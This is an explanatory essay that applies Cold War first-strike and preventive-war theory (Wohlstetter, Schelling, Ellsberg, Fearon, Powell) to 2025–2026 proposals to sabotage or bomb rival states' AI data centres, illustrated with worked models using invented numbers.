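# Disarming First Strikes and Preventive Denial Strikes in the AI Rivalry

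## Two reasons to strike first

A first strike is an attack on a state that has not yet attacked. The term comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, when American and Soviet planners asked whether one side could destroy the other's missiles and bombers on the ground and so escape retaliation. Since 2025, writers on security have also discussed sabotaging or bombing the data centres where a rival is building advanced artificial intelligence. Much of this writing borrows the Cold War vocabulary, but an attack on data centres leaves the victim's weapons intact, so the victim can still retaliate.

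Suppose, with invented numbers, that State A fires at State B's 400 missile silos and destroys 380 of the missiles inside. B's leaders can then retaliate with only 20 missiles, and must send their orders over damaged radio links. Now suppose that A instead bombs a data centre where B is three months into training a new AI model, and the fire destroys the chips, the cooling plant and the electrical substation. B has lost a very expensive building and perhaps a year of work, but it still has 400 missiles and working radio links, so it can do anything to A that it could have done the day before.

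A state's retaliatory force consists of the weapons and command systems it would use to answer an attack. Command systems include warning radars, communication links and the leaders themselves, and they count because a missile is useless to a government that cannot order its launch. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. It depends on what survives, so the size of the peacetime arsenal is a poor guide to it. Suppose A attacks B, which has N warheads. If a share s of them survives and a share p of the survivors gets through A's defences, B can expect N × s × p warheads to arrive. B has second-strike capability if that number is at least as large as the number A's leaders would find unacceptable.

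A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys enough of a rival's retaliatory force to make its reply bearable. In the imagined attack on the 400 silos, with one warhead on each missile and no defences, destroying 95 per cent of the missiles would leave 400 × 0.05 × 1 = 20 warheads for the reply. Few governments would accept 20 nuclear explosions on their cities, whatever they stood to gain, so such an attack would probably have failed, and the attacker would need to destroy almost every missile.

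A preventive denial strike aims to stop or delay a capability that a rival is still building. Its benefit is measured by how much later the rival gets the capability than it would have without the attack. A partly successful strike can still be useful. If A destroys half of B's AI chips, it may gain some months, and the surviving chips are not weapons aimed at A.

The two strikes also differ in what A needs from B afterwards. A disarming strike that works leaves B unable to make a devastating reply. After a denial strike, B can still reply however it likes, and A is betting that B's leaders will judge a lost data centre not worth a war. A's own retaliatory force makes that judgement more likely, since a large reply from B would bring a large reply from A. A denial strike against a nuclear power therefore depends on deterrence, which a disarming strike is supposed to abolish.

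### Why the attacker moves now, and what the attack destroys

A state attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to attack and that war will come within hours or days whatever it does. It attacks preventively when it believes its rival is growing stronger and thinks fighting later would be worse than fighting now, though it may expect no attack this year.

The other question is whether destroying the target removes force the rival could use today or a capability it would have had later. The answer to the timing question does not determine the answer to this one, so the combinations are best shown in a table.

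| Why the attacker moves now | The attack destroys retaliatory force | The attack destroys a future capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemptive:** the attacker believes that its rival is about to attack | Preemptive disarming strike: the attacker hits missiles before they can launch | Almost empty: the rival's attack arrives anyway |
| **Preventive:** the attacker expects to be worse off if it fights later | Preventive disarming strike: the attacker hits an arsenal while it is still small enough to destroy | Preventive denial strike: the attacker hits a reactor, factory or training site before the rival can use the product |

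Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on its airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of preemption, although the targets were aircraft rather than missiles and historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. Around 1950, some American officers advocated preventive disarming through war with the Soviet Union while its nuclear arsenal was small. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a standard case of preventive denial.

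The remaining cell is hard to fill because the belief that an attack is coming gives a government no reason to prefer targets that its rival is still building. Suppose A's intelligence service reports that B will launch its missiles tomorrow. A has a few hours and a limited number of weapons that can reach their targets in time. A weapon used on a silo may stop a warhead, but one used on a half-built reactor, or on a model that B will finish training in the spring, does nothing to stop the coming attack. A might still bomb the reactor as a side task, to be better placed in the second year of a long war.

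Two cases only look like exceptions. In the first, the data centre is already running software that B needs for tomorrow's attack, such as a system directing a cyberattack on A's power grid. Destroying the building might blunt the attack, but only because the software is already a weapon in use, so the case belongs in the left-hand column. In the second, A learns that B is days away from completing a decisive AI system and decides it must act before then. This attack is preventive, though people readily call it preemptive because A faces a deadline. The system's completion is imminent, but B may have no plan to attack anyone once it is complete.

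The columns divide attacks by their effect more than by the technology involved. A ballistic missile factory is clearly a military target, but bombing it removes only the missiles that B would have received later and leaves those already in silos intact.

### What AI compute is

AI compute means the chips, data centres and power supply that companies use to train and run AI models. The most important chips are accelerators, which carry out enormous numbers of multiplications at once. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for combining them. To train a model, the chips pass text, code and other data through it, measure how wrong its predictions are, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat, for weeks or months in the case of the largest models. Running a model uses the weights, without changing them, to answer a question or carry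 out a task.

AI training is concentrated in large sites mainly because thousands of chips work on one shared set of weights and must keep exchanging corrections, so companies pack them close together and join them with very fast links. In written testimony for a hearing of the US House select committee on China in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan described American data centres as reaching gigawatt scale and holding hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A site that draws so much power needs substations, transmission lines and acres of cooling equipment, which nobody can hide from a satellite. Running a copy of a trained model takes far less hardware, often a single server or a few racks, and a company can put copies in as many cities as it likes.

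The separation is imperfect because developers can spread a training run over several sites if they accept slower links. Training now also includes long periods when copies of the model practise tasks and learn from the results, and that work is easier to spread out. Still, a rival is most likely to be training its next model at its biggest sites, so they are the natural target for anyone who wants to delay it.

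Weights complicate the attacker's task because they are files, which are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists espionage and stolen or released weights among the ways a laggard could quickly catch up with a leader. Easy copying also protects the owner. Engineers save the half-trained weights at intervals so that they do not lose the whole run to a hardware fault, and they can keep those copies anywhere. Bombing a data center destroys its chips, but it destroys the model only if every copy of the weights was in the building.

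In the imagined attack on the data centre, B mostly loses machinery. Its finished models keep running at other sites. If B stored last week's weights elsewhere, it can resume the interrupted run once it finds enough other chips. How long that takes depends on how many it has left and whether it can buy or make more. Chan described Chinese AI laboratories, especially start-ups, as short of compute because of American export controls on advanced chips and because they have less capital. If so, China would find a burnt-out site harder to replace than the United States would.

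### Why strikes on compute are under discussion

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) brought the idea of attacking a rival state's AI projects to a wide audience. They proposed that great powers deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening "preventive sabotage", a scheme they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In August 2026 the idea appeared in advice to the US government from a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. Stokes argues that AGI could shift power between the United States and China through faster economic growth and new military capabilities, among other routes, and recommends a scenario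 exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing it. Press coverage revealed that he also discusses bombing, which the executive summary does not mention. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a state in second place could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." The Chinese portal 中华网, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, adds that the options include strikes before China has AGI, and that Stokes wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify such action.

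Strikes of that kind count as preventive denial. None of these accounts describes Stokes as believing that China is about to attack the United States or that Chinese data centres hold the means to retaliate against an American attack. The reason to strike is a forecast that China would be a stronger rival if it had AGI. On present evidence, China is also unlikely to take the lead. 中华网 reports that Stokes cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that American models are some months ahead, and treats a Chinese lead as the result of a surprise breakthrough. The side that expects to end up weaker has the preventive motive, and in 2026 that description fits China at least as well as the United States.

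Some of Stokes's own findings weaken the case for striking. According to CNAS's summary, AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to apply it to particular tasks at a tolerable cost, and sometimes that might not work. The only justification for a preventive attack is that facing China later would be much worse than facing it now. If AGI brought its owner gradual and patchy gains, that might not be true even in five years. Stokes divides the race into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. Stokes warns that these phases could blur together if AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable. A government that planned to wait until the last safe moment might then strike years too early or find that the moment had passed.

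A strike in the third phase, when one state alone has AGI, also fits the category poorly. By then it would hit data centres running a finished system, whose weights China could have copied elsewhere. The strike could slow China's use of the system and delay the next one, but it could hardly stop China from having AGI. Whether the system would also count as part of China's retaliatory force depends on what the Chinese military was using it for.

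Some attacks on data centres fit neither column of the table. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the prospect that adversaries will attack data centres to harm a rival. Such an attack would hurt the owner much as an attack on an oil terminal would, and it could succeed even if it disabled no missiles and delayed no AI model.

Even a pure denial strike on China would be very dangerous, as Stokes acknowledges. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes the judgement that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Wilkins quotes the view that cyberattacks, by contrast, "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight,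 a Washington watchdog group, told reporters that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, according to 中华网. These are all predictions about what leaders in Beijing would do with an arsenal that the attack had left intact. A planner considering an attack on the silos would first have to estimate how many missiles might survive.

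## How a disarming first strike makes a crisis unstable

American analysts took up this kind of estimate in the summer of 1951, when the Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation in California, how well its bombers could fight after an atomic attack. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared several ways of basing the bombers planned for 1956 to 1961. Most of these, about 1,600, were B-47 jets, which could reach a target and return without refuelling only if it was within 1,750 nautical miles. The Air Force had planned to keep most of its bombers on 30 bases in the United States and, once war began, to move the B-47s to about 70 overseas bases closer to their Soviet targets.

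The bombers' survival depended mainly on whether they were still parked when the bombs fell. The RAND team calculated that one mass Soviet attack, with 120 atomic bombs assigned to the American bases, could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. If the crews had enough warning to fly away, the loss would drop below 20 per cent. In a fleet of 1,600, roughly 1,300 bombers would survive instead of 300. But many bases were too close to the edge of the planned radar network to get enough warning. The overseas bases were even more vulnerable, because five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, open to attack from submarines, and most crews there would have no time to evacuate.

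Flying every mission from the United States with tanker aircraft would have avoided the overseas bases, but attacking the same Soviet industrial targets this way would have cost more than three times as much as refuelling on the ground. The team preferred to keep the bombers at home and land them overseas only briefly, for fuel. It also wanted the bombers to leave their bases faster when threatened. Radar operators would keep a statistical count of unidentified aircraft, and a high enough count would automatically trigger an evacuation, perhaps two or three times a year. The Air Force could tolerate that many false alarms because the team separated evacuation from attack, so the crews could simply land again.

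Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that even these defences would be useless against an intercontinental missile. Such a missile would arrive with essentially no warning, and the Soviet Union might have one by the end of the decade.

### Why owning weapons is not enough to deter

Albert Wohlstetter, who led the bomber study, took the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. Many politicians and commentators then believed that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet attack would be folly even if Moscow had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter counted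 only the bombs that the United States could still deliver after an attack, rather than all those it owned beforehand. Even if the ten bombers stood on ten separate sites in very strong shelters, he put the chance of any one of them surviving at about one in a million.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. **Operating in peacetime** at a bearable cost and without serious accidents. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and one Soviet missile costing about 16 million dollars might destroy it on an unprotected base. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would spend about a tenth as much as the defender.
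2. **Surviving the attack.** Bombers on alert deep inside a radar network had good chances against other bombers and poor ones against missiles fired from the sea. Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile did best, because they moved and hid.
3. **Deciding to retaliate and getting the order through.** Here the submarines did badly, since an enemy could jam long-distance radio and destroy communication centres.
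4. **Reaching enemy territory** with enough fuel to finish the mission. In the early 1960s most American bombers, or their tankers, would still need to land somewhere overseas on the way home.
5. **Getting past fighters and missile defences.** The Polaris and Minuteman missiles were small, which made them easier to hide or disperse but left little room for decoys.
6. **Destroying the target** in spite of shelters. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. If the inhabitants had strong blast shelters, the attacker would need about 60.

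A force has to clear every one of these hurdles, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at each. If a bomber has a 0.8 chance at each of the last five, its chance of completing the mission is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Even that may overstate the force's chances. A lack of fuel stops only the planes that can't find it, but if no order to retaliate gets out, every surviving plane stays on the ground.

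The attacker can also choose when to strike and exploit whichever hurdle the defender handles worst. Wohlstetter thought that some military writers, who took comfort from how little anyone knew about such a war, were confusing American ignorance with Soviet ignorance. Even if American planners did not know how accurate Soviet missiles were, that would hardly deter Soviet planners, who could test the missiles.

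### Counting the survivors

The survival hurdle is easy to estimate for missiles in fixed launchers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that State B has 200 launchers at known sites and State A fires two warheads at each, using 400 in total. Each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, after allowing for duds and misses. A launcher survives only if both warheads fail, which has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of happening. B can therefore expect 200 × 0.09 = 18 launchers to survive.

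Eighteen is the average number of survivors, and if each warhead succeeds or fails independently, the actual number will usually fall between 10 and 26. But a flaw in the guidance system, or a wrong estimate of how much blast a silo can withstand, would make many warheads fail together. If the true chance of a kill were 0.5, about 50 launchers would survive, and A's leaders might not find out until B retaliated. Adding warheads also brings diminishing returns. Aiming a third warhead at every launcher would take 200 more warheads and cut the expected survivors from 18 to about five.

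The sum covers only launchers that A can find. One undetected submarine with 16 missiles would nearly double B's surviving force. Better ways of finding submarines, including any that AI makes possible, would let A target those missiles too.

The number of warheads A can put on one missile also matters. If each missile carries one warhead, A empties 400 launchers to destroy 182 of B's and gains less of an advantage than it may have hoped for. If each carries ten, A needs only 40 missiles. A missile with ten warheads in a vulnerable silo is therefore both a good first-strike weapon and a tempting target.

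In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) used a similar calculation to show that disarmament can make a first strike easier. Suppose a defender needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Against 200 missiles, the attacker must fire slightly more than 200 to bring the survivors below 100. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 it needs more than 2,400. So if both sides have 200 missiles, each has almost enough to disarm the other, but if both have 800, each has only about a third of what it needs. A treaty that cut both forces from 800 to 200 would therefore give each government more reason to fear a surprise attack.

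### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

If a disarming strike might succeed, two governments can end up at war even though neither wants one. Crisis instability means that, during a crisis, the advantage of striking first gives each side a reason to attack because it fears the other will. In Schelling's example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and so may shoot first. Each can also realize that the other is thinking this, which makes waiting look even more dangerous.

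Schelling wanted to know whether calculating governments could reason themselves into war like this, or whether it takes panic. In an earlier version of the chapter, the RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether a small initial chance of attack grows through a "multiplier" as each side adds its fear of the other's fear. One method would be to list the chance that B wants to attack, the chance that B thinks A wants to attack, the chance that B thinks A thinks B wants to attack, and so on. Schelling rejected this method because each probability is a separate guess that can't be calculated from the ones before it.

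He then tried a game in which each player has a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, perhaps because it is irrational or because somebody sends off the bombers by mistake. Both players know both chances. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player and a war that both start at once is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Peace is the best outcome for both, so a sensible player attacks only if it fears that the other will.

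With these numbers, fear justifies an attack only if the rival's chance of attacking senselessly is above 0.5. Suppose the chance is 0.2 on each side. Each player calculates that waiting is still better and knows that the other has made the same calculation, so both wait. War can still start by accident, but their fear of each other doesn't add to the risk. If B's chance is 0.8 and A's is 0.2, A attacks in self-defence, and B attacks too because it can foresee A's attack. The risk of war therefore stays at the level set by accidents and senseless attacks until either player's chance of attacking senselessly passes 0.5, at which point war becomes certain.

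This result is more reassuring than the story of the burglar, but it depends on the players making firm decisions and knowing the odds. In Schelling's analysis, the gradual spiral returns when the players are nervous. If fear makes one man's finger tremble on the trigger, and seeing this frightens the other man, a shot becomes more likely from both sides even though neither has decided to fire.

A government's warning system can make a crisis unstable in much the same way as nerves can. Its operators can miss a real attack or mistake something harmless for one, and unless their equipment improves, reducing one error means accepting more of the other. Suppose that A's leaders, worried by a crisis, tell their commanders to act on weaker evidence. This makes A safer from a surprise attack but more likely to start a war by mistake. B's leaders now face a more dangerous rival and may loosen their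 own rules, which gives A a reason to loosen its rules further. Each step makes sense for the side that takes it, but both governments would be better off if neither had taken any.

The two sides would find it hard to agree to stop, because an agreement would mostly have to cover instructions about how long to wait and how sure to be before striking, and neither side can inspect the other's instructions. Schelling suggested working on equipment instead. Each side could visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise, or the richer side could pay for the other's radar. He compared the two governments to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, and said that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

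The Air Force had a partial answer for bombers, known as "fail-safe", which Wohlstetter described. On a serious but ambiguous warning, the bombers would take off, fly part of the way and turn back unless they received a definite order to continue. If the alarm was false and the radio failed, they would still come home. No one could reliably call back a missile, so a government that relied on vulnerable missiles had to either fire on doubtful evidence or risk losing them.

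### How much fear is enough

A simple model shows when fear of attack makes striking the better choice. It is only an illustration, and it uses invented numbers for State A's losses under each of the four combinations of choices.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0 | b |
| **A strikes** | a | c |

Peace costs nothing. If A strikes while B is waiting, A suffers a, the damage from whatever B has left. If A waits and B strikes, A suffers b, and if both strike, A suffers c. Let q be the chance, in the minds of A's leaders, that B is going to strike. Waiting then has an expected cost of q × b. Striking has an expected cost of q × c + (1 − q) × a. Striking is better when

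q × b > q × c + (1 − q) × a,

which rearranges to

q > a / (a + b − c).

Suppose first that both sides have vulnerable forces, with a = 20, b = 100 and c = 70. The threshold is then 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.4. At a 40 per cent chance of attack, waiting and striking both give A an expected loss of 40. Above that, striking gives the lower expected loss, even if A's leaders think an attack is less likely than not.

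Now suppose both sides have submarines at sea and strong silos. Striking first no longer prevents a terrible reply, so a rises to 90, and c rises to 95 because B's attack does almost as much damage whatever A does. With b still at 100, the threshold is 90 / (90 + 5), or about 0.95. A's leaders would have to be almost sure the missiles were coming, and few intelligence reports can justify that much confidence.

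This result depends on b − c, the damage that A avoids by striking when B is going to attack anyway. If an attack is certain, A cannot have peace and can only choose between b and c. Striking reduces the damage by 30 in the vulnerable case and by 5 in the survivable case. If b − c were zero, as it is for a strike on a data centre that directs no weapons, the threshold would be 1 and no amount of fear would make striking the better choice.

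The threshold also depends on a, the loss from attacking by mistake. Raising a from 20 to 60 in the vulnerable case, and changing nothing else, lifts the threshold from 0.4 to 0.67. Schelling expressed the same rule as odds. A should strike when the odds of an enemy attack are higher than a / (b − c), the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. In the vulnerable case, the threshold odds are 20 to 30, which is again a probability of 0.4.

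The RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". His paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) treats the special case in which an attacker suffers the same damage whether or not its victim was about to strike. Then c equals a, and the threshold simplifies to a / b. Ellsberg used it to judge a plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could easily destroy the missiles in a surprise attack, so they would add little to the damage Moscow suffered if it struck first. But they would make an American first strike much more damaging. In the model, b rises for Moscow while a barely moves. If b goes from 100 to 130 in the vulnerable case, the Soviet threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.25. The missiles would also be useful for little except a first strike, which would give Soviet leaders more reason to expect one. So q might rise just as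 the threshold fell.

Wohlstetter had likewise warned that a force able to destroy the enemy's weapons but unable to survive an attack looks like preparation for a first strike, whatever its owner intends.

The model also assumes that a side loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes, and Wohlstetter thought this might not hold in a real crisis. He imagined Soviet leaders who were losing a war on their borders and feared that revolt in an allied state would spread to Russia. If waiting means a loss of d even when no attack comes, a − d replaces a in the formula. With d = 10, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25 when forces are vulnerable, but only from about 0.95 to 0.94 when they are survivable. Governments with secure weapons can therefore suffer serious political setbacks before a first strike starts to look attractive. If d is larger than a, A prefers to strike even if it expects no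 attack, and its motive is then preventive.

Schelling concluded from this reasoning that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before people, because a country whose weapons are safe has no reason to fire early. A weapon that can hit only cities is defensive in this sense, horrible as it is, because its owner gains no advantage by firing first. He thought the US Navy should search as hard as it could for ways to detect submarines, but that Americans should hope it found none, because Soviet leaders who trusted their own submarines would have less reason to fire early. Ellsberg's critical risk also implies that each side is safer when its rival's retaliatory force is secure.

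### Whether a first-strike advantage is enough to cause war

The political scientist Robert Powell (1989) asked whether an advantage to striking first leads to war. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, he constructed games that have this advantage but remain completely stable, and he identified four general conditions that guarantee stability. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on the first-strike advantage, when stability depends on how several factors combine.

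A small change to the model above, which is not one of Powell's games, suggests how this can happen. Suppose that A can also end the crisis by conceding the point in dispute, at a loss of 15. In the vulnerable case, if A's leaders put the chance of attack at 0.45, the expected loss is 45 from waiting and 42.5 from striking, so A does better to strike than to wait, but better still to concede. If B's leaders know that A would rather concede than strike, they have less reason to fear a strike and so less reason to launch one. Neither side strikes, even though the advantage of going first is as large as before.

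The escape works only if the concession ends the danger. If A's leaders thought the chance of B attacking even after they conceded was more than about one in three, striking would look best again. They might also refuse to concede if they expected a new demand the following month.

Later work with formal games partly supports Powell. *Crisis stability games* (1993) extended a then-recent model of escalation and showed that the solution could switch from no preemption to preemption, depending on the game's structure and the values assigned to its outcomes. A proof that one game is stable is therefore weak evidence about a crisis in which leaders have moves the game leaves out.

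Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, studied two cautious players in dispute over a resource. If conflict would do them little harm and the first mover has a large advantage, toughness on one side makes the other side tougher, much as Schelling feared. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to back down. Nuclear war is about as harmful as a conflict can be, which seems to favour Powell. But a disarming strike is meant to keep the harm to the attacker small. A government that believed it could destroy all but a few of its rival's missiles might therefore think that Schelling's conditions applied, even if it was wrong about the missiles.

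Powell's result is a good argument against the claim that a first-strike advantage must lead to war, but a weaker one for tolerating vulnerable forces. Leaders who can concede may still avoid disaster with a threshold of 0.4, though they have much less room for errors such as a misread radar screen than they would at 0.95.

The historical record also gives reason to doubt that fear of a surprise attack regularly leads governments to start wars. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995), Dan Reiter looked at wars between states since 1816 and found only three that began mainly because one side feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

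One likely reason is that a state that strikes first suffers politically. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff asked to strike first from the air. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she expected to need American help and did not want Israel to look like the aggressor. In the model, such blame raises a, the loss from striking a waiting rival. If it added 20 to a in the vulnerable case, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.57. Meir was nearly certain that the attack was coming and still chose to wait, so she must have expected the political harm to be considerable or the military gain from going first to be rather small.

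Defenders of the theory can reply that most of these wars are a poor test of it. Armies without nuclear weapons can rarely disarm an enemy in a morning, and Israel's success against the Egyptian air force is famous partly because it was unusual. In most of the crises that Reiter's finding covers, b − c was probably small, so the theory predicts that governments would wait. Schelling's game also predicts that fear adds nothing to the risk of war until the fear crosses the threshold, so he would expect long stretches of calm.

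The nuclear powers also acted on the worry about disarming first strikes. They spent enormous sums putting missiles in submarines and hardened silos, which may be part of the reason there has been no nuclear first strike. But if defenders of the theory that vulnerable weapons make crises unstable can say that peace among states with secure weapons fits the theory, and attribute peace among states with vulnerable weapons to luck or political restraint, then peace is little evidence for or against it.

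Even a low rate of preemption would not be very comforting for nuclear weapons. RAND researchers defined first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear attack on an opponent's homeland over some period, such as 100 years. If a century brought ten serious crises, each with a 5 per cent chance of such an attack, the first few would probably pass without one, but the chance of at least one attack over the whole century would be about 40 per cent.

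Reiter's three cases are also less clear-cut than the count suggests. In July 1914 Russian mobilisation left German generals only days to act, because their war plan required them to defeat France before the Russian army was ready. But Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had said before the crisis that Germany should fight soon, because Russia expected to complete a large expansion of its army by 1917. He feared both a possible attack that summer and a stronger Russia three years later.

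## How a preventive strike buys delay

Moltke feared a stronger Russia in 1917. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why German and Russian leaders could not have avoided war by agreeing in advance how far Russia would go in the Balkans, even if both expected Russian power to grow. Once Russia had the stronger army, its leaders would have pursued a more aggressive policy, whatever they had intended in 1914, and Austria would have had to accept it. Nobody could have held Russia to a promise of restraint, so there was little reason to ask for one.

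Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two states would both gain from a bargain, but one will have a reason to break it later, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. In a preventive war, the rising state is the one that cannot bind itself. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if the rival never attacks. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled so much oil that American governments would have had to bargain with it on bad terms.

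Fearon thought that preventive motives had mattered more often than preemptive ones, which fits Reiter's short list of preemptive wars. But he was cautious about how much preventive motives explain. German leaders in July 1914 seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so fear of Russian growth probably made them more willing to risk a war, rather than determined to have one.

### The arithmetic of waiting

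Fearon's model shows how large a shift in power has to be before war looks better than peace. In this example, which uses invented numbers, State A is strong now and State B is catching up. They dispute a prize worth 1 a year, which they can divide between them. Both discount the future by a factor of 0.9 a year, so 1 next year is worth 0.9 today and 1 the year after is worth 0.81. The whole prize, held forever, is therefore worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. The winner of a war keeps all of it permanently. War imposes a one-time loss of 1 on A, and B has a 0.4 chance of winning a war this year.

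If A fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of getting the whole prize, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

Suppose that A waits, and that B's chance of winning will be 0.8 from next year. A war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to A. B can therefore offer A just 0.1 a year, which is also worth 1 in total after discounting, and A will accept. To keep the peace this year, B can at most let A have everything for the year, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at best 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to A, and A does much better by fighting now.

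If B's chance rises only to 0.45, a war next year is still worth 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5 to A, and B has to offer terms at least that good. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, slightly more than 5, so A keeps the peace.

In general, A prefers war when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are B's chances of winning now and later, c is A's cost of war and δ is the discount factor. With these numbers, A fights if B's chance will rise above about 0.456.

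Even in the first case, there is a peaceful bargain that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that war costs B 1 as well. Fighting now is worth 5 to A and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to B. If they split the prize permanently, with 0.55 a year for A and 0.45 for B, A gets 5.5 and B gets 4.5. But next year B could get 7 by fighting, and A would accept 0.1 a year rather than fight, so B would have good reason to reopen the deal. Fearon pointed out that A has a commitment problem too. If A could commit itself to fight next year over any cut in its share, B could not force it to accept less, and A would not need to fight now.

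Raising A's losses from war helps less than one might expect, because it also lets B demand more from A later. If A's losses were 4 instead of 1, fighting now would be worth only 2. But next year A would accept nothing rather than fight, so waiting would be worth at most 1. A's losses must exceed 5, half the value of the prize, for peace to be the better choice however much B grows. War between two states with second-strike capability would surely cause greater losses than that.

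This calculation does not include the chance that B is about to attack, which determined the outcome in the model of reciprocal fear. A may therefore choose war even if it understands B's aims perfectly and is certain that B will never attack.

### Shifts in power, large and small

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell generalised Fearon's result. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power between rounds is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In his model, war permanently destroys a share d of the prize. If the states are very patient, the declining one fights when its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than d / (1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rise must be more than 0.25, for example from 0.4 to above 0.65. If war destroys half of it, the rise would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

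Powell also found that the same condition covers preemptive war. A state that negotiates today instead of attacking lets its rival strike first tomorrow, and if striking first is a great advantage, that is also a large shift in power. A government can shrink this kind of shift by putting missiles in submarines, but that does nothing about a rival whose economy or laboratories are growing faster.

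In Fearon's model, B grows stronger whatever anyone does, but in reality governments decide whether to build a bomb. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added that decision to the model in a paper that *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, introduces to general readers. If A can see everything B builds, the threat of attack stops B from building, and there is no war. If A cannot see, B may be tempted to build in secret. A knows this and may attack on weak evidence, sometimes hitting a state that was building nothing. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also depends on rivals being able to see what the other builds, because a threat of sabotage can deter only projects that a rival expects its opponents to notice.

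Writers on AI have begun to apply the commitment problem, but they do not always distinguish preventive from pre-emptive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's work to argue that there is a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. By Fearon's argument, such a war would be preventive, because the attacker would be attacking because of what its rival will be able to demand later.

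### When a limited strike pays

Fearon's war settles the dispute for good. A government that bombs a reactor or a data centre usually hopes for something smaller, which is that its rival will get the new capability later and will not go to war over the damage. Such a strike pays if

chance of success × years of delay × value of a year > expected cost of the reply.

A year of delay is worth the difference between what the attacker gets in a year when its rival lacks the capability and what it gets in a year when the rival has it. In the earlier example, while B's chance of winning a war is 0.4, A can get 5 by fighting, so B must leave it 0.5 a year. Once B's chance is 0.8, A gets only 0.1 a year. Each year of delay is therefore worth 0.4 to A. A strike with a 0.75 chance of causing two years' delay is worth 0.75 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.6, if we ignore discounting over so short a time.

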